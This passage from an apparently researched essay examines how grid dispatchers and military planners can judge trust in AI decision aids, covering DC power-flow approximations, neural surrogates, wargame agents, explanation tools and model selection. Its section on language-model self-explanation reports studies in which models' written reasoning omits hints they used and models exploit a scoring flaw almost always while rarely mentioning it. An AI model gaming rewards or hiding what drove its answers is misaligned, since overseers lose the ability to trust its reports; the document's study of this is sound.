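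But heavy loading widens the angles and tends to pull voltages down. *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018) recommends the approximation for lightly loaded systems and warns against treating it as accurate beyond a certain operating point. The approximation is therefore least accurate under heavy loading, when the dispatcher most needs a correct figure.

The direction of the error depends on which quantity the software calculates. The percentages above apply when it calculates the flow from the angle. When it calculates the angle from the flow, the DC figure is too low. With both voltages at 0.9, a flow of 0.7 needs an angle of about 60 degrees, but the DC formula gives 40. The DC formula also has no maximum, whereas the sine curve peaks at 90 degrees. A dispatcher who sees only DC results therefore has no warning that a line is approaching the most power it can carry.

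Overloads raise a similar problem, because how much a line heats up depends on current, not power. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* shows how the DC approximation turns a limit on current into a limit on power by assuming normal voltage. At 0.9 of normal voltage, the same power needs about 11% more current, so a line that the software shows at 95% of its limit would be at about 106%.

The approximation also omits reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but takes up capacity and affects voltages. *Algorithms for Optimal AC Power Flow in the Presence of Renewable Sources* (2018) warns that a plan based on DC equations may not satisfy the full equations, and that the approximation can't be used in several important practical situations because it fixes voltages and ignores reactive power.

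*A Linear-Programming Approximation of AC Power Flows* (2012) notes that many decision-support frameworks for power systems already use the linear formula, so this simplification is not specific to AI. An AI tool can inherit it if designers train the tool on a DC simulator or use DC equations to check its recommendations. The tool could then score perfectly in every test and still miss the overload at 106%, because the simulator used to score the tests has the same error.

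### Learned surrogates

Engineers build a surrogate model by running a slow, accurate solver on many grid states and training a neural network to reproduce its answers. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes surrogates as fast in use but resource-intensive to train, with a "(usually) small approximation error".

It matters to an operator that a surrogate is only usually accurate. The paper examines CANOS-PF, a surrogate for a standard 14-node test grid. Its researchers used optimisation to search for inputs on which the surrogate's output differed greatly from the true solution. A low average error on a test set can't rule out such inputs, so it doesn't limit how wrong the surrogate can be. Their results led the researchers to call for more work on verification and robust training.

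AI models often perform worse outside the conditions they were trained on. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reports that neural networks for AC power flow degrade when they are moved from small grids to larger ones or when the grid's layout changes. It tests whether more varied training data and randomly dropping parts of the network's structure during training can help.

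*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) is more optimistic, claiming accurate predictions for most single outages without specific training on them. But a dispatcher checks single outages because any one of them might happen, so she needs to know which ones the model may not predict accurately. The paper also reports success on grids of up to 2,000 nodes, although only after further training on the larger grids.

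An invented example shows how large the gap between test and use can be. Suppose a surrogate for the single line above learns only from examples in which both voltages are 1. It could reproduce sin(d) perfectly and show no error on any test drawn from the same examples. But when both voltages drop to 0.9, it overestimates the flow by 23%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the surrogate can't learn the effect of voltage from examples in which voltage never varies.

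Even a small error can mislead, depending on which quantity it affects and in which direction. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) finds that small voltage errors in four neural surrogates with different designs could produce large violations of power balance, the requirement that the power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it.

For example, a short line might carry 175 MW with an angle difference of 1 degree. If one surrogate puts the angle at each end 0.05 degrees too high, the difference is still 1 degree and the flow is right. If another puts one end 0.05 degrees too high and the other 0.05 degrees too low, the flow is wrong by about 17.5 MW, or 10%. Both surrogates have the same average angle error, so if a vendor reports only that average, the dispatcher can't tell how accurate the flows are.

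### What the agents see in a combat simulation

Black and Darken deliberately simplify combat in their wargame research. They train software agents in Atlatl, a combat simulation on a board of hexagons, and hope eventually to build an AI adviser for military planners. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying out moves and receiving rewards. Units start with 100 strength points and leave the game if they fall below 50. A side scores by damaging enemy units and holding cities.

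In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (Black and Darken, 2024), an agent with the full view receives 18 layers of numbers, each the size of the board. Separate layers show, for example, the strength of enemy units, the terrain and who holds the city. On a board of 12 × 12 hexagons, that makes 2,592 numbers for every move. The compressed view always has 18 layers of 7 × 7, or 882 numbers. The software produces it in four steps:

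1. It centres the board on the unit that is about to move.
2. It copies the two surrounding rings of hexagons without compression.
3. It divides the rest of the board into 24 sectors of 15 degrees and multiplies each value by a weight that falls with distance. The weight is 0.775 at four hexagons, 0.55 at five and 0.325 at six.
4. It adds up the weighted values in each sector, caps the sum at 1 and puts it in the outer ring of the 7 × 7 grid.

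Different situations can therefore look almost identical to the agent. One enemy at full strength, four hexagons away, gives a value of 0.775 in the layer for enemy strength. Two enemies at 89% strength, five and six hexagons away in the same direction, give 0.779. The software also caps the value at 1. Full-strength enemies at four and five hexagons add up to 1.325, so a third enemy behind them doesn't change the capped value. Black and Darken acknowledge that the sums can be misleading, but expect the agent to have enough information for good near-term decisions.

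The printed formula for the weights appears to be wrong, since it gives negative weights beyond about 17 hexagons when the lowest should be 0.01. This would not have affected the published tests, which used boards of 12 × 12 at most. But anyone who bases process trust on a model's documentation also needs evidence that the software does what the documentation describes.

Black and Darken trained a separate agent for each board size and each view, with 10 million training steps apiece. They then ran 100,000 games with random starting positions against a scripted opponent that follows fixed rules. They also had the script play against itself. The table gives some of the average scores:

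| Board | Compressed view | Full view | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 |
| 7 × 7 | −154 | −809 | 133 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 |

The agent with the compressed view beat the agent with the full view at every board size. This is good evidence that an abstraction can improve decisions when training time is limited. But leaving out information can't explain the result on the smallest board, where the compressed view covers every hexagon at full detail and contains more numbers than the full view (882 against 162). Black and Darken suggest that centring the view on the moving unit made learning easier, which seems likely.

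The compressed agent beat the scripted opponent only on boards up to 5 × 5. Black and Darken expect more training to raise that limit. The agent trained against the same opponent it faced in the tests, so the results don't show how it would do against other opponents.

Starting positions matter too. In a preliminary experiment by Black and Darken on a 10 × 10 board with a single fixed starting position, the compressed agent scored 1,071 and the script 814. In later tests on boards of the same size with random starting positions, the compressed agent averaged −620 and the script 135. The experiments also differed in the number of units and the amount of training, so the comparison is rough. Still, a planner who saw only the first result would have trusted the agent far too much.

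### Several models and three levels of command

In the doctoral dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) also tried combining models. On a 5 × 5 board, the software could choose from eight behaviour models, four scripted and four learned. A separate neural network for each model predicted the final score if that model played out the rest of the game. Before every move, the software chose the model with the highest predicted score.

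The combination averaged 130.5 points over 100,000 games, compared with 80.3 for the best single model. It used even models that did badly alone, including one with an average of −18 that made about 3% of the moves. Black leaves open whether that model was better in those positions or the predictions were wrong.

The predictions are themselves simplified. Each assumes that the enemy will follow the same script as in training and that one model will play the rest of the game, although the software may switch models at the next move. The predictions missed the final score by 65 to 80 points on average, more than the combination's 50-point advantage over the best single model. The software can still choose well if the predictions rank the models correctly often enough, but a predicted score is a poor guide to how a particular game will end.

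Black trained one of the learned models on a proxy objective, which was to occupy cities and keep its units grouped around them. Although the game awards points for holding cities, this model had the worst average score of all eight, at −103. The game's score is also a proxy, because Black and Darken use cities to represent every operation in which troops seize and hold something. A high score is therefore at best indirect evidence of sound military advice.

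Black then arranged the models in three levels for 20 × 20 boards, with 9 to 27 units on each side:

- A commander chooses one of nine areas for its forces every 40 turns. Games last at most 80 turns, so it decides about twice.
- Managers under the commander choose smaller objective areas, each for a group of three units.
- A model for each unit chooses one of seven actions, either moving or attacking in one of six directions or passing.

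The upper levels have less detail. In Black and Darken's example, the commander's view shrinks a 20 × 20 board to 5 × 5, and each number is the sum of the values in 16 hexagons. The commander can tell roughly how strong the enemy is in a block, but not where in the block the units are. Balis and O'Neill expect AI to make this kind of simplification for a headquarters.

The full system averaged −949 over 10,000 games, while the simple script averaged 94. Black suggests several possible causes, including that the choice of areas was coarse, that bad decisions passed from one level to the next, and that he tuned the parts separately. The experiments don't show which mattered most.

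With a scripted commander and manager, the system averaged −921 when each unit used a combination of models and −152 when each unit used the simple script. Combining models had worked well on small boards, but here it made the result much worse. Separate tests of each part of a system therefore give an operator little reason to trust the whole system.

### What should process trust attach to?

An operator can reasonably trust a claim that a model's error stays within a stated limit under stated conditions (the model's validity range), but it makes little sense to trust the model's process in general. She then has to judge whether the limit is small enough for her decision.

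For the line without resistance, the claim can be exact. The DC formula gives a flow within 5% of the sine formula if the angle difference is at most 15 degrees and both voltages are between 98.5% and 102.5% of normal. Stating only the angle range would leave out voltage variation, the larger source of error.

Whether a 5% error matters depends on the decision. If the DC formula gives a flow of 80% of the line's limit, the sine formula would give between about 76% and 84%, and the dispatcher can leave the line alone. If the DC formula gives 97%, the range is about 92% to 102%, and she can't tell whether the line is overloaded. She then needs a better model, or a rule that makes her act well before the limit.

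Engineers can rarely state an exact error limit for a learned model, because they estimate the limit from tests rather than derive it from a formula. Suppose they test a surrogate model on 1,000 randomly chosen grid states and find no error above 5%. They can then be 95% confident that the error exceeds 5% in fewer than about 0.3% of states drawn in the same way. The test provides very little evidence about storms if the sample contained almost none. It also doesn't rule out rare inputs with large errors that a deliberate search might find.

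A validity range may be incomplete, because whoever writes it has to choose which conditions to list and may omit one that later turns out to matter, just as a model's designer may omit a variable. The surrogate trained only at normal voltage would probably have come with a range for angles and nothing about voltage, because its builders had never seen voltage make a difference. A stated range is still better than a general assurance of accuracy, because other people can check it and add what is missing.

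A model can sometimes still be useful outside its range. If the dispatcher knows that voltage has fallen to 0.9, she can divide the DC loading of 95% by 0.9 and get a much better estimate of 106%. She can do this because she knows which assumption has failed and whether the error makes the answer too high or too low. She usually knows neither with a learned surrogate, so she has more reason to stop using it outside its range.

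## Can explanations and tests show an operator that the simplifications are sound?

An operator can judge a model's simplifications by looking at how the model reaches its answers or at how good the answers are. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish intrinsic trust, which rests on a model's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which rests on its observed behaviour or on someone else's assessment. Patients might trust one doctor because she cites respectable studies and another because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. A dispatcher can seek process trust in either way.

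Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the reasoning the model actually uses, and that this reasoning match her own ideas of good reasoning for the task. A newcomer to power grids could follow every branch of a small decision tree without knowing whether they were the right branches, while an experienced dispatcher would notice at once if a tree for predicting overloads left out temperature.

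Jacovi and Miller also hold that people trust a model to do something specific, called a contract, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract. For a dispatcher, the contract could be a validity range. Knowing where a model fails can make even a poor one useful. Suppose a model's overload warnings are right in 90% of summer cases and 10% of winter cases, with equally many of each. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. But a dispatcher who knows the pattern can follow the model in summer, do the opposite in winter and be right 90% of the time.

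In their terms, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else must be causing it, such as an attractive interface. Trust can be unwarranted in this sense even when the model is good.

### How a post-hoc explanation works

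A large neural network has no reasoning that a person can simply read, so researchers have built tools that explain its answers afterwards (post hoc). One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It explains one prediction at a time:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
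4. It fits a simple model, often a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the answers.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. For example, they might show that temperature raised the predicted load on a line and wind lowered it.

The simple model is an approximation of the network, which is already an approximation of the grid. Suppose a network predicts that a line will be at 90% of its limit at 34°C. In this network, each extra degree adds 1 percentage point up to 35°C and 4 points above that. An explanation tool that fits a straight line, here with equal weights and one copy per degree, would give different answers depending on how far it varies the temperature:

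| Temperatures in the altered copies | Reported effect of one extra degree |
|---|---|
| 33 to 35°C | 1.0 points |
| 32 to 36°C | 1.6 points |
| 30 to 38°C | 2.0 points |

Each figure correctly summarizes its own range, but the dispatcher sees only one of them. For a forecast of 38°C, she will expect a loading of 94% if she sees the lowest figure and 98% if she sees the highest. The network would predict 103%.

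Explanations can also be unstable. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) warn that small changes in the inputs can greatly change the explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They also note that SHAP's computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An exact calculation for 30 inputs must consider about a billion combinations, although faster approximations exist. Srivastava et al. consider both methods useful for tuning algorithms but unsuitable for urgent, high-stakes decisions.

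Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the grid. For the surrogate trained only at normal voltage, such an explanation would show that voltage had no effect on the answer. This would help a dispatcher notice the missing variable only if she already knew that voltage matters, and even then she couldn't tell from the explanation how large the resulting error was.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

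Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether LIME could expose a bad model. They deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the parts of the images that led to the predictions. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The conditions were favourable because the students had studied machine learning, the flaw was visible in the images, and snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf or a husky.

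Explanations can also increase trust in a bad system. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with the help of an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was more accurate than they were. Explaining why it might err, for example because shadows can resemble a human shape, increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted. Students had learned a reason for the errors but not how often they occurred, which they needed to know to decide whether to rely on the detector.

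*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger study of transparency, with 3,800 people across four experiments. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and its formula was either shown or hidden. The first experiment divided 1,250 people among these four versions and a group with no model.

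People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how few bedrooms there were, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The most surprising result was that people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same. The researchers had made up this apartment, so it had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how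 far the two groups' estimates were from the formula's prediction, but in both experiments the people who saw the formula estimated the price less accurately.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and two further experiments give this explanation some support. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that certain apartments were unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared.

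If so, a warning that today's voltage is outside a model's validity range may help a dispatcher more than a display of its equations. But the participants were members of the public, and in the first two experiments they received a flat $2.50. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust requires risk, and someone buying an apartment might look more closely at the bathrooms. A trained dispatcher might also spot an implausible coefficient that a member of the public would miss.

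The effort needed to check an AI's answer also affects whether explanations help. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. A larger reward for accuracy also reduced overreliance. So a list of the inputs that most affected a recommendation probably won't help a busy dispatcher much, because she can't check it quickly. But she can run a single case to check a statement that a particular line will reach 104% of its limit if another line fails.

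Srivastava and colleagues tried giving people the facts of the situation before the AI's advice, without explaining the AI. Online volunteers played the commander of a spacecraft and decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Only some first saw information about satellites, weather and entry angle. Everyone made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. There were two studies, each with 90 participants. The AI was always right in one study, and in the other it was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather.

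When the AI was wrong, people who had seen the background information agreed with its advice significantly less often. Average agreement fell towards 40%, so many people still followed bad advice. The information also took more effort to use, and participants, unlike many operators, had no time limit. The AI failed in certain weather, and the information included the weather, so people had the clue they needed. A control-room display would help as much only if its designers already knew the conditions in which the AI fails.

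### A checklist that tracks trust

Some organisations use a checklist to decide whether a system tells its users enough. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) adapts nine standards that US intelligence agencies apply to human analysts' reports, such as naming sources, stating uncertainty and considering alternatives. Users rate a system from 1 to 4 on each standard, so total scores range from 9 to 36.

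Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the checklist on people who do similar work for a living. They built a fuller and a plainer version of each of two tools. One compared a traveller's face with an ID photo, and 146 airport security officers used it. The other summarised documents, and 23 intelligence analysts used it to look for a terrorist threat in a fictional city. The fuller version of the face-matching tool showed its confidence in each match, where its training images came from and an account of how it reached its decision.

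| | Officers, fuller | Officers, plainer | Analysts, fuller | Analysts, plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST rating | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.8 out of 5 | 3.3 out of 5 |

In both experiments, people who gave higher MAST ratings tended to report more trust. On the trust questionnaire in the table, the difference between versions was significant for the officers but not for the much smaller group of analysts. Performance did not differ significantly between versions in either experiment. The officers took about two seconds longer per decision with the fuller version.

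The face-matching algorithm was right about 95% of the time on its test data but only about 56% of the time on the harder photographs, which made up at least half of the 80 pairs. If exactly half the pairs were hard, the software alone would have scored about 75%, close to what the officers scored with its help. This rough estimate suggests that the extra information didn't help officers much in deciding when to overrule the software.

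Both versions used the same matching algorithm, so the officers' higher trust in the fuller one can't have come from better matching. Whether that trust was warranted depends on the contract, meaning what an officer trusted the system to do. The displayed confidence figure gave officers some reason to trust the fuller version to indicate when a match was uncertain, but an officer who trusted it more to match faces correctly had been misled by the extra detail.

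This matters if design teams use MAST as a target. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which teams choose target ratings and revise a system until users give it those ratings. It also reports that many earlier studies found explanations made systems seem more trustworthy without substantially improving decisions. A team could therefore reach its target and increase trust without improving anyone's decisions. MAST is a reasonable way to check what information is missing from a screen, but it shouldn't replace a test of whether people make better decisions.

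### Can a language model explain itself?

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own advice, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of account can be plausible yet omit what determined the answer, so they may not replace a separate tool such as LIME. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reveals the real influences on the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. In such cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the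 time for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

The researchers also trained models in artificial settings where a wrong answer could earn a reward through a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

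Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), compares a model's explanation with its internal workings. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed one pathway estimating the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. The answer was correct, but the explanation described a different calculation from the one the model had used.

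A model's written reasoning is more informative on harder problems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. This makes sense, because a model that needs the written steps to reach an answer can't easily leave them out.

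These percentages come from older models, so they are weak evidence of the rate for a current one, but the difficulty for an operator doesn't depend on the exact rate. Suppose a language model recommends opening a switch and gives the load on a line as its reason, when it actually followed a suggestion that the dispatcher's colleague left in the shift log. The load figure may be correct and the recommendation may be good, but the dispatcher would count the software's advice and her colleague's suggestion as two independent opinions when they were only one. She has found a real problem if the written reasoning contains a wrong figure or a false assumption, but she learns much less if it contains neither.

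### Track records and stress tests

Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. According to Jacovi and Miller, an evaluation is a sound basis for trust if three assumptions hold: its data represent the cases the model will be used on, those cases don't change much over time, and the measure of success reflects what the user wants. The face-matching algorithm, for example, was tested on data that were too easy. Its 95% score was accurate for those data but gave little indication of how accurate it would be on the harder photographs.

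Data from actual use are the most realistic evidence, but the operator's actions can hide whether the model was right. Suppose a model warns of an overload 50 times, the dispatcher opens a switch each time, and no line overloads. The switching may have prevented 50 overloads, or every warning may have been false and the switching unnecessary. To find out, someone has to work out afterwards what would have happened without the switching, which usually requires another model.

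Some organisations also gather evidence too slowly. *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill's RUSI paper on military command, compares armed forces with financial firms, where trading frequently tests an AI's decisions. Armed forces don't fight routinely. The effects of a decision may also take a long time to appear, and many other events influence those effects. Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence, but they only approximate war.

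Designers can build a test set from storms, missing sensor readings or deliberate attempts to deceive the model, and so check a specific contract that ordinary use would rarely test. Such stress tests are good at finding failures, but passing one shows only that the model handled the difficulties the test's designers had thought of. A test made entirely of storms also doesn't show how often the model will fail over a year.

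A system's stated confidence can't replace testing, because it is another output of the model and needs its own test. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 warnings, about 180 of them should turn out to be right. Balis and O'Neill cite a 2021 news report about a US Air Force targeting AI whose supposed success rate was 90% when the real rate was closer to 25%.

Tests and track records can establish that a model works without showing why. If a model ignores voltage, its results won't show that the variable is missing, but someone who understands the model could predict the failure before the first low-voltage day.

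### Checking advice against a simulation

Besides relying on past results, a control room can use a simulation to check a recommendation before anyone acts on it. In *eGridGPT*, a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose this for a language model that would advise grid operators. The model would suggest actions, and a digital twin (a physics-based simulation kept up to date with data from the real grid) would calculate their effects. The software would show the operator only the suggestions it classed as safe. The operator could ask for further scenarios, such as a communications failure, and would make the final decision.

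The report describes a concept and includes no trial with operators. Its one preliminary result is for an easier task, matching equipment names between the models a utility uses for live operation and for planning. The language model did this within minutes, whereas staff usually take several weeks. The result is useful, but it isn't evidence that the language model gives good switching advice.

A simulation is good at catching confident answers that violate the laws of physics, but it can't catch errors it shares with the language model. Choi and colleagues plan to train the language model partly on synthetic data from digital-twin simulations. If the same twin also checks the model's advice, a mistake in the twin could affect both the advice and the check, so agreement between them would prove little. The check is stronger when the simulation uses different equations and data, and when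 a different team built it.

Filtering also changes what the dispatcher can learn from experience. Suppose 20 of the language model's 100 suggestions are unsafe and the twin catches 18 of them. She sees 82 suggestions, and only two, about 2%, are unsafe. She may conclude that the language model is excellent, although one in five of its suggestions was unsafe. That much trust would be reasonable in the model and twin together. But if the twin failed and the language model kept running, her experience would badly mislead her. Showing her a count of rejected suggestions would give her a better idea of what each part contributes.

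The filter also can't reveal a good action that the language model never suggested. All the options on the screen may be safe while a cheaper or more effective one is missing.

### Trusting the people who built it

Most operators can't inspect a model or test it thoroughly, so they rely on people who can. Jacovi and Miller count expert opinion as one source of extrinsic trust, and it is also the basis of the transitive trust that Balis and O'Neill describe. If an engineer studies a model's reasoning directly and tells the dispatcher that it is sound, the engineer's intrinsic evidence becomes extrinsic evidence for the dispatcher, who has to judge the engineer instead of the model.

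Jacovi and Miller point out that an expert may assess a model without being vulnerable to its errors. Balis and O'Neill learned from a retired colonel that the French Army required the supervisor of its parachute-packing machine to jump with a randomly chosen parachute the machine had packed, which exposed him to its errors.

The jump was almost worthless as a statistical test, because one success is compatible with a very high failure rate. It would take about 300 successful jumps in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 parachutes fail. The jump was persuasive because the supervisor knew far more than one jump could show. If he had seen the machine pack badly, he would presumably have refused. The random choice also mattered because it stopped him from packing one parachute with special care.

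The jump still could not protect anyone from an honest mistake, because the supervisor would have jumped just as willingly if he had misunderstood the machine. Experts make such mistakes about AI. Jacovi and Miller cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust in models.

A software vendor could adapt the idea by letting customers choose test cases at random and by accepting a financial penalty for failures, both of which would make its assurances more credible. But a packing machine does nearly the same job every time, whereas a grid model is applied to new combinations of weather, demand and faults. A random sample of last year's cases is therefore weaker evidence about next year than a randomly chosen parachute is about the rest of its batch.

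Balis and O'Neill also favour bringing developers and users closer together, and report that French procurement lets some military units deal directly with AI suppliers. Such contact is probably most useful for simplifications that an engineer chose and can explain, and less useful for features that a neural network learned. Transitive trust therefore weakens when users no longer know the developers, and also when developers know less about their own models.

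### Should operators insist on interpretable models?

Balis and O'Neill argue that demanding a high degree of explainability is "not a permanent solution" for defence. They say this demand already keeps armed forces from using some of the more powerful kinds of AI, and that users will need other grounds for trust as systems become harder to follow. They describe an explanation as "a story about a decision", which may be compelling without being true. Rigorous testing may be enough to justify using a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, but trust in it would be blind without adequate testing.

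The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is equally sceptical of post-hoc explanations but reaches a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal that model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. She recommends using a model that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum with a few terms.

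A simpler model may lose some accuracy, but Rudin maintains that the loss is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful measurements. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal history predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts. Grid readings and patient records are often data of this kind. The case for a black box is stronger with images and raw sensor signals, which are harder to handle with simple models, although Rudin describes interpretable methods for images too.

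A comparison of decision-support systems should include the errors that operators correct as well as the accuracy of the models alone. Suppose that in 100 cases a black box is right 94 times and an interpretable model 92 times. If operators catch one of the black box's six errors and four of the interpretable model's eight, and never reject correct advice, the black box leads to 95 correct decisions and the interpretable model to 96, even though it is less accurate alone. But if interpretability doesn't help and operators catch only one of the eight errors, the interpretable model leads to 93 correct decisions and the black box is better.

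The apartment experiments are a problem for Rudin's argument, since people who saw the formula were worse at catching its largest error. They don't refute it, because operators under time pressure aren't the only people who can inspect a model. An engineer with a week to spare could notice that the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and correct it before anyone uses it. Interpretability may therefore improve process trust more by helping engineers find such errors than by showing operators how the model works.

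Knowing a model's assumptions also helps when conditions change, because a user who knows which assumption has failed may be able to correct for it, as with the DC approximation at low voltage. So Balis and O'Neill's argument is strongest where a black box is clearly more accurate and its users can test it on enough realistic cases. Military command often doesn't allow enough of this testing because, as Balis and O'Neill themselves note, armed forces gather evidence slowly. Where a simple model performs about as well as a black box, an organisation has little reason to accept the black box and then try to explain it.

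## How can an operator tell which model fits the situation?

The model with the best average accuracy can still be the wrong one to use today. Suppose two models forecast a power line's load an hour from now, as a percentage of its limit. In conditions like those in its training data, model A is wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average. In unfamiliar conditions, such as a storm that has put several lines out of service, it is wrong by 6.0 points. Model B is cruder and is wrong by 3.2 points on average in both. If unfamiliar conditions made up 10% of last year, A's average error for the year was 2.4 points, so an operator comparing yearly averages would choose A, even though its error in unfamiliar conditions is nearly twice B's.

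### The selection rule

For the situation at hand, an operator should choose the model with the lowest expected loss, counting the cost of checking it and the option of using no model at all. Expected loss is the harm that each possible outcome would do, weighted by its probability. If harm is proportional to error and p is the chance that conditions are unfamiliar, then:

expected loss of A = 2.0 × (1 − p) + 6.0 × p = 2.0 + 4.0p

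expected loss of B = 3.2

Model A is better only when p, the chance of unfamiliar conditions, is below 0.3, the point at which the two are equal. The comparison uses one-hour forecasts for both models because error also tends to grow with lead time.

| Chance of unfamiliar conditions | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.14 |
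| 10% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

The last column shows how much a dispatcher's expected loss would fall if she could find out which conditions she was in before choosing. Checking helps most near 30%, where she is least sure which model to use. At 5% she should skip any check that adds more than 0.14 to her expected loss, for example by using up time she needs for switching.

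Using neither model may be even better. Suppose she could move power off the line as a precaution, and doing so would be as bad as an error of 3.0. She should then use A when the chance of unfamiliar conditions is below 25% and take the precaution when it is higher. She should never use B, even though it does better than A in storms.

The 30% figure also depends on how harm grows with error. Suppose the errors are always exactly the sizes given and do harm only when they exceed the dispatcher's safety margin. With a margin of 5 points, B's errors never do harm, so A can't be better. With a margin of 3 points, B's errors always do harm and A's do so only in unfamiliar conditions, so B can't be better.

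In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice formalized this kind of choice as the algorithm-selection problem. Given a set of problems, a set of algorithms, some measurable features of each problem and a measure of performance, the task is to find a rule that uses a problem's features to pick the algorithm that will perform best. A person or software can apply such a rule, as Black's software did when it switched between wargame models. Either can use only features that are visible before the choice. The operator can't see in advance whether the conditions are ones in which A fails, so her main task is to estimate the chance of those conditions from what she can see. She needs only good reason to think that the chance is above or below 30%.

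### Estimating the chance of unfamiliar conditions

Unfamiliar conditions are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper on military AI, gives an example from a fatal accident in 2018 involving Uber's automated driving system. The system recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as someone crossing the road away from a junction or walking beside a bicycle.

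The easiest aid to use is a model's documented conditions of use. If model A's documentation limits it to grids with at most one line out of service, and two are out, the dispatcher can set it aside without using statistics. But the list of conditions, like any validity range, may be incomplete.

Local validation means running a model on the operator's own past cases before relying on it. She can use it to estimate how large A's errors are on her grid and how often each kind of condition occurs. It is weakest for rare conditions such as severe storms. Last year's frequency is only a starting point. If 10% of last year's evenings were unfamiliar and tonight's forecast is for gales, the chance of an unfamiliar evening tonight is well above 10%.

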